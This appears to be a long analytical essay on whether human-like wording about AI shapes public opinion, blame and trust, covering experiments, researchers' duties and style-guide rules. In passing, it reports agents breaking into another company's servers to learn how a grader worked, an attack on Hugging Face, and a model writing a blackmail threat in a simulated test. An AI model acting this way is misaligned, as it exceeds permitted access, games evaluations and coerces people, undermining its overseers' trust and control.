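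Worry about losing control fell least among readers of the danger packet, so relative to the other readers, they apparently became more worried. Hou and colleagues' test of this outcome was inconclusive because it compared the danger group only with its own earlier answers. Comparing the groups with each other also strengthens their result on safety testing, where confidence fell in the danger group and rose in the other four.

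The subject of an article also seems to have mattered more than its wording. Agreement that humans may lose control fell about 0.37 points less among people who read about language models than among those who read about recommendation systems. Changing the wording made a difference of only 0.12 points for language models, and 0.06 points in the opposite direction for recommendation systems.

### How small an effect could the experiment miss?

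A Bayes factor depends on how large an effect the researchers expect if there is one. Hou and colleagues assumed that the wording would typically shift answers by about 0.4 points in either direction on a five-point scale. The danger packet, which contained three articles about catastrophe, shifted views of AI's effect on society by that much. The results are therefore mainly evidence against the idea that changing the verbs has as large an effect as reading those articles.

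The researchers repeated the analysis with an expected effect half as large. The evidence still leaned towards no effect on nearly all outcomes, but for language models only 2 of the 13 passed the threshold of 3, down from 7 with the original assumption.

The results for language models, the subject of most of the debate, are also less certain than the combined result. For the language model packets alone, seven outcomes favoured no effect and five, including fear of losing control, were inconclusive. The last outcome, on teachers, leaned weakly towards an effect (1.6), which is not surprising for one result among 26 comparisons. The share of readers who expected AI to match human teachers rose from 30% to 34% with the human-like version, with no such rise for the plain version.

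For the question about society, the published figures imply a margin of error of about 0.15 points for language models. An immediate effect larger than that is unlikely, at least among people like the participants, who were mostly under 40 and spoke English as their main language. They had also heard a lot about AI before the study, and 89% had used a chatbot, so a single plain packet was unlikely to undo the effects of that exposure.

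The researchers didn't ask whether the human-like version made AI seem more human. Readers may not have inferred a mind from "think" and "decide", or they may have done so without changing their opinions. In a short writing task, readers of the human-like language model packet used no more human-like wording than readers of the plain one (a Bayes factor of 18 for no difference), which slightly favours the first explanation.

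### From one success to the next task

Hou and colleagues asked about AI in general and its future, but people also form expectations about narrower questions, such as whether a chatbot that can solve an equation can be trusted with a tax return. Inferring one ability from another usually works when judging people, because someone who can do calculus can also add, but it often fails for AI systems, as it did for the small maze models.

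*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expected an AI agent's abilities to be closely correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't. People also tended to overestimate the AI's performance compared with their own, and never fully learned its strengths and weaknesses. Experience with an AI may therefore not be enough to correct false expectations about it.

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) studied how people use what they have seen a model do to judge what else it can do. These judgements were predictable, but they didn't match the models' actual abilities. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could therefore perform worse than less capable ones on the tasks people chose to give them.

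An invented example shows how this is possible. A shop owner has 50 sums and 50 tax questions. The weaker chatbot gets 96% of sums right but fails at algebra, so the owner uses it only for sums. The stronger one solves the algebra, so the owner also gives it the tax questions. It gets 98% of the sums and 70% of the tax questions right, and the weaker chatbot would have done worse on both.

| | Weaker chatbot | Stronger chatbot |
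|---|---|---|
| Tasks the owner hands over | 50 | 100 |
| Right answers | 48 | 84 |
| Wrong answers | 2 | 16 |
| Result if a right answer saves $5 and a wrong one costs $5 | $230 gained | $340 gained |
| Result if a right answer saves $5 and a wrong one costs $50 | $140 gained | $380 lost |

A description could make this mistake more or less likely. People expect general abilities to carry over to other tasks, so telling them that a chatbot "understands mathematics" could lead them to expect good answers about tax. That is a plausible reason to prefer a narrower description, such as "it solved 19 of 20 algebra problems", but Hou and colleagues' questions don't test it. A direct test would give two groups the same evidence of success, each in one of these wordings, and ask them to predict how the chatbot would do on other tasks.

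The difficulty of a task may also affect how people judge an AI system's failures. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) proposes that people consider more than how often a system overlooks someone on the tracks. They might forgive a miss in poor light or at a great distance, and judge one more harshly if they can't see why it happened. If so, people's expectations of AI depend partly on which of its mistakes seem understandable to them.

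### Knowing less and wanting it more

Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found that people with lower AI literacy (less objective knowledge about AI) were typically more receptive to it (more inclined to use it). According to the abstract, reprinted in New Savanna's *Lower AI Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025), this pattern appeared in data from several countries and in six further studies. People in four surveys had expected the opposite.

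Tully and colleagues attribute the link to a sense of magic. People who know little about AI are more likely to feel awe when it does something that seems to require a uniquely human quality. As this account predicts, the link depended on the type of task. Differences in how capable people thought AI was did not explain it. But people already differed in their knowledge of AI before taking part, so other differences between them, such as schooling, could account for part of the link.

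The finding complicates the usual case for plain descriptions. Tully and colleagues warn that explaining how AI works may make it less appealing, and suggest that an "aura of magic" could help companies find customers. If they are right, companies have a commercial reason to describe their products mysteriously, and a reader who loses interest after a plain explanation may be better informed. The finding also suggests that human-like wording would most affect people with little technical knowledge. Hou and colleagues recruited such people and found little immediate effect, though they did not measure awe or willingness to use AI in daily life.

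### Who gets the blame

Many critics think describing AI in human terms protects companies from blame. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) argues that such language in policy documents can shift perceived agency away from developers and institutions. In a post that Hurley reproduces, Matthew Kenney objects that anthropomorphizing these systems "shifts the blame from the company to some abstract entity".

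Participants in Hou and colleagues' study judged six short scenarios before reading and six similar ones afterwards. In one, a restaurant's chatbot gives a customer the wrong opening hours. Participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system from most (1) to least (3) responsible. The table shows the average ranks for the language model packets, with Bayes factors in favour of no effect.

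| | Human-like version, before and after | Plain version, before and after | Bayes factor, language models | Bayes factor, both technologies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | 1.77, 1.72 | 1.85, 1.75 | 2.6 | 6.7 |
| Developer or deployer | 2.06, 2.09 | 1.97, 2.01 | 4.9 | 6.4 |
| AI system | 2.17, 2.19 | 2.18, 2.25 | 2.8 | 7.3 |

Readers of both versions held the user most responsible and the AI least. The developer's rank changed by almost the same amount in both groups. Readers of the human-like version placed slightly more responsibility on the AI than readers of the plain version did, and that responsibility shifted from users instead of companies. The difference was only about 0.05 of a rank and could easily be due to chance.

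Dorsch and Deroy also found no significant difference in how much blame a car's AI received from people who had read a definition of "trustworthy" and people who had read a definition of "reliable". Neither experiment supports the claim that human wording shifts blame from companies to machines.

However, neither tests the situation critics worry about most, in which a newspaper describes the accident itself in human terms. In Hou and colleagues' study, the packets differed in wording but the scenarios didn't, so the experiment tests only whether human wording in one text affects judgments about an unrelated accident. The ranking also always included the developer, whereas a headline such as "AI agents go rogue" may leave the company out. And a ranking can't show whether participants thought a company should pay a fine, because they could have ranked it second and still held it largely responsible.

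The complaint also combines two features of a sentence, whether it uses human-like language and whether it names the company. "OpenAI's agents wanted to learn how the grader worked, so they broke into another company's servers" does both, while "An intrusion took place" does neither. People can credit an agent with wishes and still hold somebody else responsible for it, as they hold parents responsible for their children and employers for their staff.

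In her Columbia Journalism Review column *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'*, Anika Collier Navaroli criticises human-like wording because it hides companies' responsibility for flaws in their systems. But to explain recent AI safety failures, she compares the agents to a child in her family who worked out a hotel's Wi-Fi password and had "a ton of motivation". Perhaps without intending to, she shows that a human comparison can also draw attention to the people responsible, since this one makes most readers think of the adults in charge.

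An experiment on blame should therefore use reports of the same incident and vary the verbs separately from whether the company is named. Hou and colleagues changed both together in some passages. Their plain packet on recommendation systems says that companies use the systems to influence what people buy, while the human-like packet describes the systems themselves as the influence. Even changing both did not noticeably affect how much responsibility people assigned to developers.

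### Whether alarm rests on wording

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face and the retellings of it made fear of AI a regular news topic. Davis, in *AI needs a new vocabulary*, argues that journalists who attribute intentions and emotions to machines can exaggerate the threat. EPIC's *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone* collects headlines that do this, such as "AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself", and calls them "fear-inducing".

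In his book *Language Machines*, Leif Weatherby, a professor of German at New York University, offers a theory of why people misread these systems. He starts from structuralism, the view that words get their meaning from their relations to other words instead of from things in the world. On this view, "dog" means what it does because of its place among words such as "cat" and "animal". According to Commonweal's *Stuck in a Groove*, Weatherby concludes that a language model produces meaning, although it intends nothing and is not a mind.

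He therefore disagrees with Bender about meaning but agrees with her about minds. According to the newsletter Robots for the Rest of Us, if fluent language requires neither a mind nor intentions, there is no point in a public debate about how determined models are to escape human oversight or whether they are going to kill us. On this view, Claude's threat in Anthropic's test is meaningful text, and any wish that readers see behind it is their own interpretation.

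Weatherby's argument is a good reason not to infer a motive from a threatening sentence alone, but a weaker reason to conclude that no motive exists. As the newsletter presents it, the argument is that language doesn't need a mind because models produce it without one. This assumes that models have no mind, which a worried reader would dispute. The argument also does little to address the danger, because agents produce commands as well as sentences, and the commands that broke into Hugging Face worked whether or not anything intended them.

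Others defend alarm by pointing to experts' past predictions. In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, Bregman (2026) describes one group of experts who sound reasonable but have been wrong about AI for a decade, and another who sound insane but have been right. He admits that he used to listen to the first group, some of whom kept predicting that AI would stop improving. Their failure is a reason to take the second group seriously. But a correct forecast of what AI will be able to do is only indirect evidence for a forecast of catastrophe, because a catastrophe would also depend on what companies and governments do.

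Some writers consider worry about AI reasonable but object to the tone of public discussion. Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, calls anxiety about AI rational but describes ten days of public conversation about it in September as "absurd and irresponsible". Farrier (2026), in *Please Stop It*, complains that news coverage that month could make readers think lines of code were becoming sentient. The coverage followed posts by a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic. Yet in the post that Farrier reproduces, the researcher accuses OpenAI and Anthropic of acting irresponsibly and "gambling with our lives", without attributing feelings or wishes to AI.

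So a text can alarm readers while barely describing AI in human terms, which fits Hou and colleagues' finding that content matters more than style. An alarming headline may also stay alarming when it is worded more plainly. "Anthropic's New AI Model Shows Ability to Deceive and Blackmail", another of EPIC's examples, could become "In a simulated test, Anthropic's new model wrote a message threatening to reveal an affair". The second headline is more accurate, mostly because it mentions the simulation, but it would reassure few readers.

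The experiment doesn't show how much the verbs add to such a story. Hou and colleagues changed the wording only in the neutral packets and left the danger packet as published, so its large effect may come partly from human-like wording. Testing this would require two versions of the danger packet with the same facts but different wording. Even then, a version that frightened people less would not necessarily be better, because whether fear is excessive depends on the actual risk, which a questionnaire about wording cannot measure.

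### What a study of repeated exposure would need

Hou and colleagues' participants took part once, for an average of 38 minutes, whereas most people encounter the phrase "AI thinks" many times a week for years. The researchers suggest that small effects could build up. But repetition can also make people stop noticing a phrase, so it is unclear whether the effects would grow or fade over time.

Surveys of the metaphors people use could help track public perceptions of AI. *From tools to thieves* (2025), a paper by Myra Cheng and others that Hou and colleagues cite, measures these perceptions through metaphors supplied by members of the public. Someone who calls AI a tool presumably expects different things from it than someone who calls it a thief. But a survey can't show whether people got a metaphor from articles or journalists got it from their readers.

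For that, researchers would have to control what people read. They could pay volunteers to get their AI news for six months through an app that randomly assigns each person to read the same stories in either human-like or plain language. The stories should include successes, failures and dangers, and both versions should name the companies equally often. The survey questions should stay the same throughout, or rotate so that each appears equally often at every stage. They should cover what the earlier experiment left out: whether AI seems human, which tasks people expect it to do, and how much blame a company deserves for a particular accident. A final survey some months after the app stops would show whether any effect lasts.

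The study would also have to be large. If answers vary as much as Hou and colleagues' figures imply, it would need about 750 people per group to detect a difference of 0.1 points on a five-point scale, and about 3,000 per group to detect 0.05 points. Answers probably drift more over six months than over one session, and some people will drop out, so the study would need more people than these estimates.

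Participants would still hear about AI from friends, advertisements and AI products. If the app supplied half of what they heard and the effect were proportional to that share, a true effect of 0.2 points would be measured as 0.1. Researchers would therefore need to record what else participants read about AI, and a finding of no difference would be weaker evidence among those who barely used the app.

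## Whether researchers owe the public accurate descriptions

It may matter whether a paper describes a model as "thinking", even though changing the verbs in an article barely changed its readers' opinions. Misleading people is arguably wrong even when it does no measurable harm, and a description can also mislead the person who writes it. Whether these reasons amount to a duty depends on who is writing, who is likely to read the text and what the writer could have foreseen.

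### Who owes what to whom

People who report on an AI system have a duty not to lead their likely readers to believe more, or less, about it than the evidence supports. This duty applies to people who write research papers, researchers at AI companies, and the press officers who turn results into announcements. They owe it to more than their colleagues because, as Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) point out in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, the readers of research papers increasingly include students, journalists and policy-makers.

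Two large professional bodies already ask for much of this. The code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM, 2018) prohibits "deliberately false or misleading claims" and requires computing professionals to disclose a system's capabilities and limitations to the appropriate parties. It also gives them "a special responsibility to provide objective, credible evaluations" to the public and others. Members of the engineers' association IEEE agree "to be honest and realistic in stating claims or estimates" and to improve society's understanding of what technologies such as intelligent systems can do.

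These codes have gaps. ACM explicitly bans only deliberate deception, so a researcher who writes "the model understands" in good faith has not broken that ban, though the sentence may still fall short of an objective evaluation. ACM also accepts complaints only about its own members and those of its special interest groups, so it can't expel a company for a misleading advertisement.

Researchers are most clearly responsible for what their words literally say, and their responsibility for foreseeable misreadings is more controversial. LaCroix and colleagues argue that whoever gives a technical meaning to a word like "hallucination" has chosen it over a new word without its everyday associations. They hold that person responsible if the public predictably misreads the word and the consequences are serious and avoidable. They don't think scare quotes or a footnote remove this responsibility.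 *A Human-centric Framework for Debating the Ethics of AI Consciousness Under Uncertainty* (2025), in contrast, recommends a precise clarification where a loaded word is hard to avoid. The two views are easier to reconcile if the clarification appears wherever the word does, because a footnote helps only the few people who read it.

Researchers have less control over later press coverage, but they have more influence over it than they may think. The best evidence comes from health research. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities with the original articles and 668 news stories. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) repeated the study with newer material.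 When a press release drew a stronger causal claim from a correlation than the article had, 82% of the resulting news stories also exaggerated, compared with 16% when it did not.

The link between exaggeration in press releases and in news is a correlation, and a finding that tempts a press officer to exaggerate may also tempt a journalist. For health advice, Bratton and colleagues found no significant link. But news stories exaggerate causal claims far more often when the press release does, and Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016) point out in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* that scientists approve their universities' press releases. Practice can also change. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) report in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* that causal overstatements became less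 common after the first study.

Researchers cannot prevent every misreading of their work. *Ten simple rules for socially responsible science* describes a study that found that men treat women's orgasms as an achievement that confirms their masculinity. The researchers stressed that this attitude is bad for both women and men, yet some outlets reported that women's orgasms benefit men. In response, the researchers restated the point in a press release and sent it to journalists they trusted to report it correctly. It seems reasonable to limit researchers' duty to checking the press release and correcting important misreadings once they appear.

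### Five arguments for the duty

Critics of human-like wording often run several arguments together. The table separates them, because they rest on different premises and can fail separately.

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | It is wrong to lead people to believe something without good evidence, whatever the consequences. Many readers will take "understands" in its everyday sense. | Researchers should not tell those readers that a model understands unless they have evidence for the everyday sense. |
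| Reliance | People who believe that a system understands a subject check its answers less. Some of the answers are wrong, and acting on them does harm. | Researchers should not encourage the belief without evidence. |
| Accountability | People harmed by an AI system need to know who built and deployed it. A sentence in which the system acts alone leaves those people out. | Researchers should name the people and companies responsible. |
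| Public decisions | Voters and legislators have to decide what to do about AI. Most can't test the systems and depend on those who can. | People who can test the systems owe the public a sound account of what they do. |
| Self-deception | A name like "understanding" can make an untested claim seem established. Researchers are less likely to test a claim that seems established. | Researchers should choose words that leave the question open. |

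The last argument goes back to McDermott's 1976 complaint about wishful names. Lipton and Steinhardt revived it in 2018, when machine learning was growing fast. They listed techniques named "curiosity" and "fear", and components called "thought vectors". They called such names "suggestive definitions", because their everyday meanings suggest things that nobody has argued for.

One example is the term "reading comprehension". Reading comprehension was once a grand challenge for AI, but researchers came to use the name for making accurate predictions on particular datasets. When others examined one of these datasets, built from news articles, they found that a single sentence was enough to answer 73% of the questions, and only 2% required combining several sentences. A researcher who saw only the name and the score could easily have overestimated the progress.

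Technical jargon can make a guess seem established, just as "understanding" can, so avoiding human words would not have prevented another of their cases. The inventors of batch normalization, a technique that makes neural networks easier to train, attributed its success to a reduction in "internal covariate shift". They never specified how to measure this shift, but another paper had called the effect "well-known" before later work suggested that the explanation may be wrong.

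Lipton and Steinhardt also hold researchers partly responsible for public confusion. They cite a European Parliament report on what rules should apply if robots "become or are made self-aware", and say human-like language in scientific papers was probably "at least partly to blame". They offer no evidence that the idea came from such papers, and science fiction is at least as likely a source. There is better evidence that researchers deceive themselves with such language than that it misleads politicians.

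### Objections to the duty

One defence of human-like language is that every science uses metaphor. Biologists, for example, write of "selection" although nobody selects. LaCroix and colleagues agree that metaphors can be productive. Psychologists' work on reward and learning inspired a family of computer algorithms, which then helped neuroscientists explain how certain dopamine-producing brain cells respond to unexpected rewards. But they reply that until the 1990s such language circulated mainly among experts who knew its limits, whereas the public now hears it too. Yet their own article cites a 1958 *New York Times* report on a computer that the US Navy expected to "be conscious of its existence", so the public has been hearing this language for nearly 70 years. A better reply is that a metaphor is harmless when readers can tell where it stops applying. Lipton and Steinhardt praise the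 paper that introduced dropout, another training technique, for confining its long comparison with sexual reproduction to a section labelled "Motivation".

*Plain substitutes can be clumsy or uninformative.* Bender and Inie admit that rephrasing "might feel awkward at first" but expect people to get used to it, as they do with other new words. That answers the complaint about clumsiness, but not the complaint that a plain sentence may explain less, as the mechanical account of the agent KAM1196A did. Lipton and Steinhardt concede that once a suggestive word has a technical meaning, later authors will confuse readers whether they keep it or drop it. So researchers can't have a duty to avoid human words in every case. The duty is strongest when they are naming something new, because choosing a better name then is almost no trouble.

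Understating what AI systems can do also misleads people. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) showed that researchers trying to resist hype had often made false claims of this kind. For example, in 2017 two researchers altered a reading test in ways that fooled the best systems but not people, and the top system's score fell from 81 to 39. By 2019, a newer system scored 89 on the original test and 69 on the altered one, but researchers were still citing the 2017 result as evidence about "current deep learning systems". Bowman also sampled ten papers on the weaknesses of language models from a 2021 conference. Five had studied only BERT, a model from 2018.

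Even writers on hype can describe AI inaccurately. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, states that only a handful of prototype self-driving cars had been tested on public roads. At the time, driverless taxis were already carrying paying passengers in Phoenix and San Francisco.

Bowman worries mainly about credibility. Suppose a company uses a program to screen job applications and can see that it saves time. If researchers tell the company that the program understands nothing, the company has little reason to believe them when they add, correctly, that it discriminates against women. Understatement also leaves governments unprepared for what later systems can do, an argument that progress since 2021 has strengthened. Bowman adds that reports of failure go out of date faster than reports of success, because developers try to keep what works and fix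 what doesn't. This objection shows that the duty of accuracy applies equally to critics.

Experts disagree about what is accurate. Bender thinks "the model answered the question" is false, while Cappelen and Dever think it is literally true. A researcher who sincerely agrees with Cappelen and Dever is not lying when writing that a model "knows" something. Both sides can still agree on what the model did in a given test. The duty to be accurate rules out presenting a disputed interpretation as a finding.

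Some readers of Lipton and Steinhardt's drafts suggested that a faster, messier process might produce more progress overall. They answered that in many cases, meeting their standards for accuracy takes only a few extra days of experiments and more careful writing. If an idea can't be expressed within those standards, they would rather have the idea than insist on the standards.

### Which arguments survive the experiments

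Hou and colleagues observe that the case against human-like language often rests on a "largely unexamined assumption" that such language changes how people see AI systems. Their experiment and the product study by Inie and colleagues found little immediate effect. These findings weaken some of the five arguments much more than others.

This most weakens the argument from reliance, which depends on wording making people check less. Hou and colleagues reply that small effects could matter when very many people read the same descriptions. If a phrase led one reader in 1,000 to accept a wrong answer, that would be 10,000 people out of 10 million, and an experiment would need about 4 million judgments per group to detect a rise from 50.0% to 50.1%. But the same could be said of almost any choice of words, so this possibility alone can't justify much of a burden on writers. The argument from reliance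 remains stronger for claims about competence and for test scores, because these give readers direct information about what they can expect.

At least for now, the argument from accountability can't rely on the claim that human-like verbs shift blame to the machine. But accountability still gives researchers a reason to report who ran an experiment, because courts, regulators and victims need that fact, even if leaving it out misleads no reader.

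The duty to be honest doesn't depend on harm, so no experiment could undermine the objection to plainly false statements. But whether a statement is misleading depends on what readers believe, which an experiment can test. If nearly everyone takes "the model thinks" as a figure of speech, the sentence misleads almost nobody and there is little to object to. Hou and colleagues didn't ask their participants how they understood the verbs, so whether readers take them figuratively remains untested.

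The argument from public decisions still holds almost entirely, and the experiment supports part of it. Articles about catastrophic risks changed readers' views of AI's effect on society within an hour. If a text's content matters that much more than its verbs, researchers should take the most care over details such as what happened, how often, and whether it happened in a simulation.

Hou and colleagues tested people reading other writers' articles about AI, so their results don't show whether researchers deceive themselves when they name and test their own systems. The argument that they do rests on cases like "reading comprehension", and no experiment supports it. A researcher could test it by giving two groups of scientists the same results under different names and comparing which further checks they propose.

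### Whether a company's researcher owes more

Companies gain from impressive descriptions. Thais reports that private investment in AI was 18 times higher in 2022 than in 2013, and that the Chinese company Baidu cheated on a well-known image recognition benchmark to support its marketing. Lipton found that investors were sometimes drawn to start-ups whose research had been in the news. But the incentive to exaggerate may be weaker than these examples suggest. In the health study by Bratton and colleagues, 57% of press releases with exaggerated causal claims received news coverage, compared with 56% of the others. This result is encouraging but far from settled, because the margin of error was about 20 points and a Dutch study found more coverage for exaggerated releases.

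A claim can be true even if the person making it stands to gain from it, and outsiders have interests too. Many leading academics receive money from technology companies, as Thais notes, and a critic can build a career on scepticism. Both ACM and IEEE therefore ask members, wherever they work, to disclose conflicts of interest.

A better reason to expect more from company researchers is that they can see failed tests, training data and full written reasoning that the company never publishes. Thais argues that when they exaggerate, customers, regulators and outside researchers have to check the claims, often without the access they need. A company researcher who calls a model "reliable" may be the only person able to correct that claim, whereas others can test the same claim from an outside researcher about as well as that researcher can.

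But these researchers often don't control what the company publishes. Under ACM's code, they should also protect trade secrets and not speak for an organization without permission. They can object to a draft or refuse to let the company quote them. The people who approve the announcement can do more, and ACM gives leaders a "heightened responsibility" to uphold its principles. So everyone should meet the same standard of accuracy, but a person's duty to disclose grows with what they know and have the power to release.

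### One sentence in three settings

Suppose a company tests a reasoning model on 2,000 arithmetic problems. The model's first figure is wrong in 500 of them, and in 310 of those it later writes "wait" and corrects it. The first figure is right in the other 1,500, but in 30 of those the model later replaces it with a wrong one. If the final answers match the last figures, these changes raise the model's accuracy from 75% to 89%.

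A researcher describing one of the 310 cases wants to write, "The model realised its mistake." The table shows what the sentence would suggest in a research paper, a system report (the document a developer publishes about a model's tests and risks) and a press release.

| Setting | Likely readers | What they may wrongly conclude | A more accurate sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | Other researchers | Something inside the model registered the error before the correction appeared. | "The model wrote 'wait' and replaced the wrong figure in 310 of 500 cases." |
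| System report | Customers, regulators, journalists | The model reliably catches its errors. | "The model corrected 62% of its wrong figures and changed 2% of its correct figures to wrong ones." |
| Press release | Journalists and the general public | The model knows when it is wrong, so nobody needs to check its answers. | "The model corrected about six in ten of its arithmetic errors before answering, and missed the rest." |

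Researchers could keep "realised" in the paper if they defined it and tested for it. They might find a pattern in the model's activations that appears after wrong figures but not after right ones, and show that suppressing it stops the corrections. Specialists could then judge whether the word fits. The press release should still avoid it, because newspaper summaries would leave out the definition.

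The system report needs to include the 2% of right figures that the model makes wrong as well as the 62% of wrong figures that it corrects. If a customer's problems are easy enough that the model's first figure is right 99% of the time, its changes would add more errors than they remove. In 10,000 such problems, the model would correct 62 of the 100 wrong figures but make 198 of the 9,900 right ones wrong.

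A newspaper might still turn the accurate press release into "AI learns to spot its own mistakes". The company would not be to blame for that headline, though its researchers should correct it if people start relying on it. If the company had written "realised" in the release, it would share the blame, because the headline would have been easy to foresee. A critic who replied that the model "merely produced the word 'wait'" would also mislead readers, by leaving out the rise from 75% to 89%.

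## Proposed rules for the words used about AI

Several groups have tried to turn the duty of accuracy into rules that writers can apply sentence by sentence. The best-known rules come from the Associated Press (AP), a news agency whose Stylebook guides many newsrooms. Bender and Inie offer substitute terms to anyone who talks about AI, Brookings proposes wording for laws, and the privacy group EPIC wants everyone to stop describing chatbots as if they were people. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* is more permissive and accepts words about the mind as shorthand if writers make clear what they mean.

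| Proposal | Addressed to | What to avoid | What to write instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP | Journalists | Language that gives AI systems human characteristics, including "he" and "she" | What the system does and how well, who built it, whom it could affect |
| Bender and Inie | Everyone, especially researchers and journalists | Six categories of human wording, from "recognition" to "tutor" | Substitute terms, and sentences in which people use software |
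| Brookings | Lawmakers and officials | "Decide" and similar verbs for what a system does | "Detect", "score" or "rank", plus the name of the responsible company or agency |
| EPIC | Everyone | Words that imply thought, feeling or moral responsibility | The effects of a product's outputs |
| *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* | Researchers and others who write about AI | Mental words that could pass for claims about a mind | The same words with an explicit scope |

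### How AP's guidance developed

AP added a chapter on AI to its Stylebook on 17 August 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that AP was also issuing rules for its own use of the technology at the time. Garance Burke, the investigative reporter who led work on the chapter, told the Reuters Institute that coverage of AI needed more rigour.

Human-like wording was only a small part of AP's guidance on AI. Meir's *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook* reports that AP wanted coverage to show how a system works, where people use it, how well it performs, whether anyone regulates it, who profits and which communities it may harm. AP also warned reporters not to quote company representatives about the power of their technology without checking their claims.

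The Stylebook's entries said that AI systems "do not have thoughts or feelings" but can respond as if they did. AP's own writers found the rule hard to follow. Their ChatGPT entry mentions efforts to understand "how it settles on its responses" and how it reaches conclusions, and says such tools have a strong command of language. If a style guide can't describe a chatbot without these phrases, reporters on a deadline will also struggle to avoid them.

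In May 2026, AP published a new edition of its stylebook with an expanded AI chapter. *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry* (Roush, 2026) reports that the new entries include "AI slop" for low-quality mass-produced content and "vibe coding" for programming with AI tools, which reporters should avoid outside quotations. Another entry describes an "AI agent" as a system designed to act autonomously on behalf of a person or institution, and advises reporters to explain the agent's specific use. So AP apparently doesn't object to saying that an AI system acts. This makes its rule easier to follow, because a reporter may write that agents broke into a server without saying that they wanted to.

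Three months later, somebody on Bluesky asked AP to ban "hallucinate" as an inaccurate term that favours the industry. PetaPixel's *AP Stylebook Was Asked to Ban 'Hallucinate' When Referring to AI Mistakes* (2026) reports only the gist of AP's answer, which was that it did not seem about to change its position but might return to the question. The existing entry allows the word if reporters explain that it refers to false or illogical output. It adds that some people in the field prefer "confabulation" or simpler terms that don't recall mental illness. But doctors use "confabulation" for the false memories of patients with certain brain disorders, so that word invites a similar comparison.

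Other suggested replacements have similar problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* mentions "mirage", which moves the illusion from the machine to the user, and "bullshit", in the philosophical sense of speech produced without concern for the truth. "Mirage" fits a false answer that a reader believes, but it's an odd name for one that nobody believes. "Bullshit" suggests a speaker who could have cared about the truth. In most news stories, "false statement" or "invented reference" would do, and neither needs a definition.

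### The rule and the reason for it

In a post on X on 23 September 2026, AP restated its rule, beginning "Artificial intelligence systems do not think, feel, want or understand." The earlier entries had said that such systems are not conscious and have no thoughts or feelings. The post added that they do not want or understand. Landymore (2026) collected the angry replies in *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown*, and three of them came from people at leading AI companies.

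Alan Rozenshtein, who works at Anthropic, doubted that a style book should make "such confident metaphysical pronouncements". Henry Shevlin pointed out that an AP film review had described the robot Optimus Prime as mourning and loving. He wrote that people often use mental words without meaning them literally, and that a style guide should distinguish "using words from believing things". Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thought AI systems clearly think and understand. He considered any definition of "think" flawed if it excludes a system that can, without help, solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems. He also called the wish to avoid human-like language "a pathology".

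AP's post combines a factual claim (AI systems don't understand) with a rule (don't write that they do), and a person can accept either without the other. Reporters write "the alleged thief" before a verdict without claiming that the suspect is innocent. AP could likewise tell reporters to avoid "understands" because experts disagree about whether AI systems understand. That would answer Rozenshtein, who objects to how confidently AP makes the claim.

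Shevlin argues that the rule does not follow from the claim. Even if no AI system understands anything, a reader may take "the computer understands" as a figure of speech. His example of Optimus Prime is less convincing than his principle, because everyone knows that Optimus Prime is fictional. Many readers of AI news are unsure what the systems can do, so it is harder for them to tell when a word is figurative.

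Ball disputes the claim itself. His example, like the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, shows that AI systems think, but only if "think" describes what they achieve and not how they achieve it. It also isn't evidence about whether they "feel" or "want". Landymore's headline presents the dispute as being about whether AI has feelings, but none of the three replies he quotes argues that it does.

AP could also treat its four verbs differently from one another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes a study by Colombatto, Birch and Fleming in which people who credited ChatGPT with more knowledge, memory and reasoning were more likely to take its advice, while those who credited it with more emotion were slightly less likely to. The study doesn't show that these beliefs affected whether people took the advice, but it suggests that an editor concerned about misplaced trust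 should worry more about "understands" than about "feels".

### Substitute words

Bender and Inie's list goes much further than AP's rule. They want replacement terms that readers can understand without an explanation, and they admit that some are clunky and longer than the usual ones. They don't think the extra length is entirely bad, because it makes people stop and consider what the technology does.

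| Usual wording | Bender and Inie's replacement | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|
| speech recognition | automatic transcription | Tells the reader what the product is for, in the same number of words |
| model mistakes | model errors | Hardly any, as most readers use the two words interchangeably |
| answer | output | Blurs the difference between a model's written reasoning and its final answer |
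| good at | good for | Rules out describing an ability that nobody wants, such as skill at breaking into servers |
| ChatGPT assisted students | the students used ChatGPT | Names the people who acted, but drops the claim that ChatGPT helped |
| hallucination | undesirable output | Adds insults, malware and answers in the wrong language |
| goal | success condition | Replaces what a system works towards with the standard for judging it |

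"Undesirable output" also worsens a problem Brookings sees in "hallucination", which is that the term lumps together different causes, such as missing source material, an unclear prompt and tampering with the training data. Bender and Inie defend their term by arguing that desirable and undesirable outputs differ only for the people who interpret them, with no fundamental difference inside the system. Their claim about the inside of the system is a process claim, so it needs evidence just as "the model knew it was wrong" does.

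Replacing "goal" with "success condition" loses the most meaning. In OpenAI's hacking test, many agents could have met the success condition by submitting their flags, but they tried to learn about the grader instead. The incident worried people because the agents' behaviour was directed at something other than the success condition. Without the word "goal", a writer has no short way to describe that mismatch, and using "success condition" in its place wrongly implies that the agents were pursuing what their developers specified.

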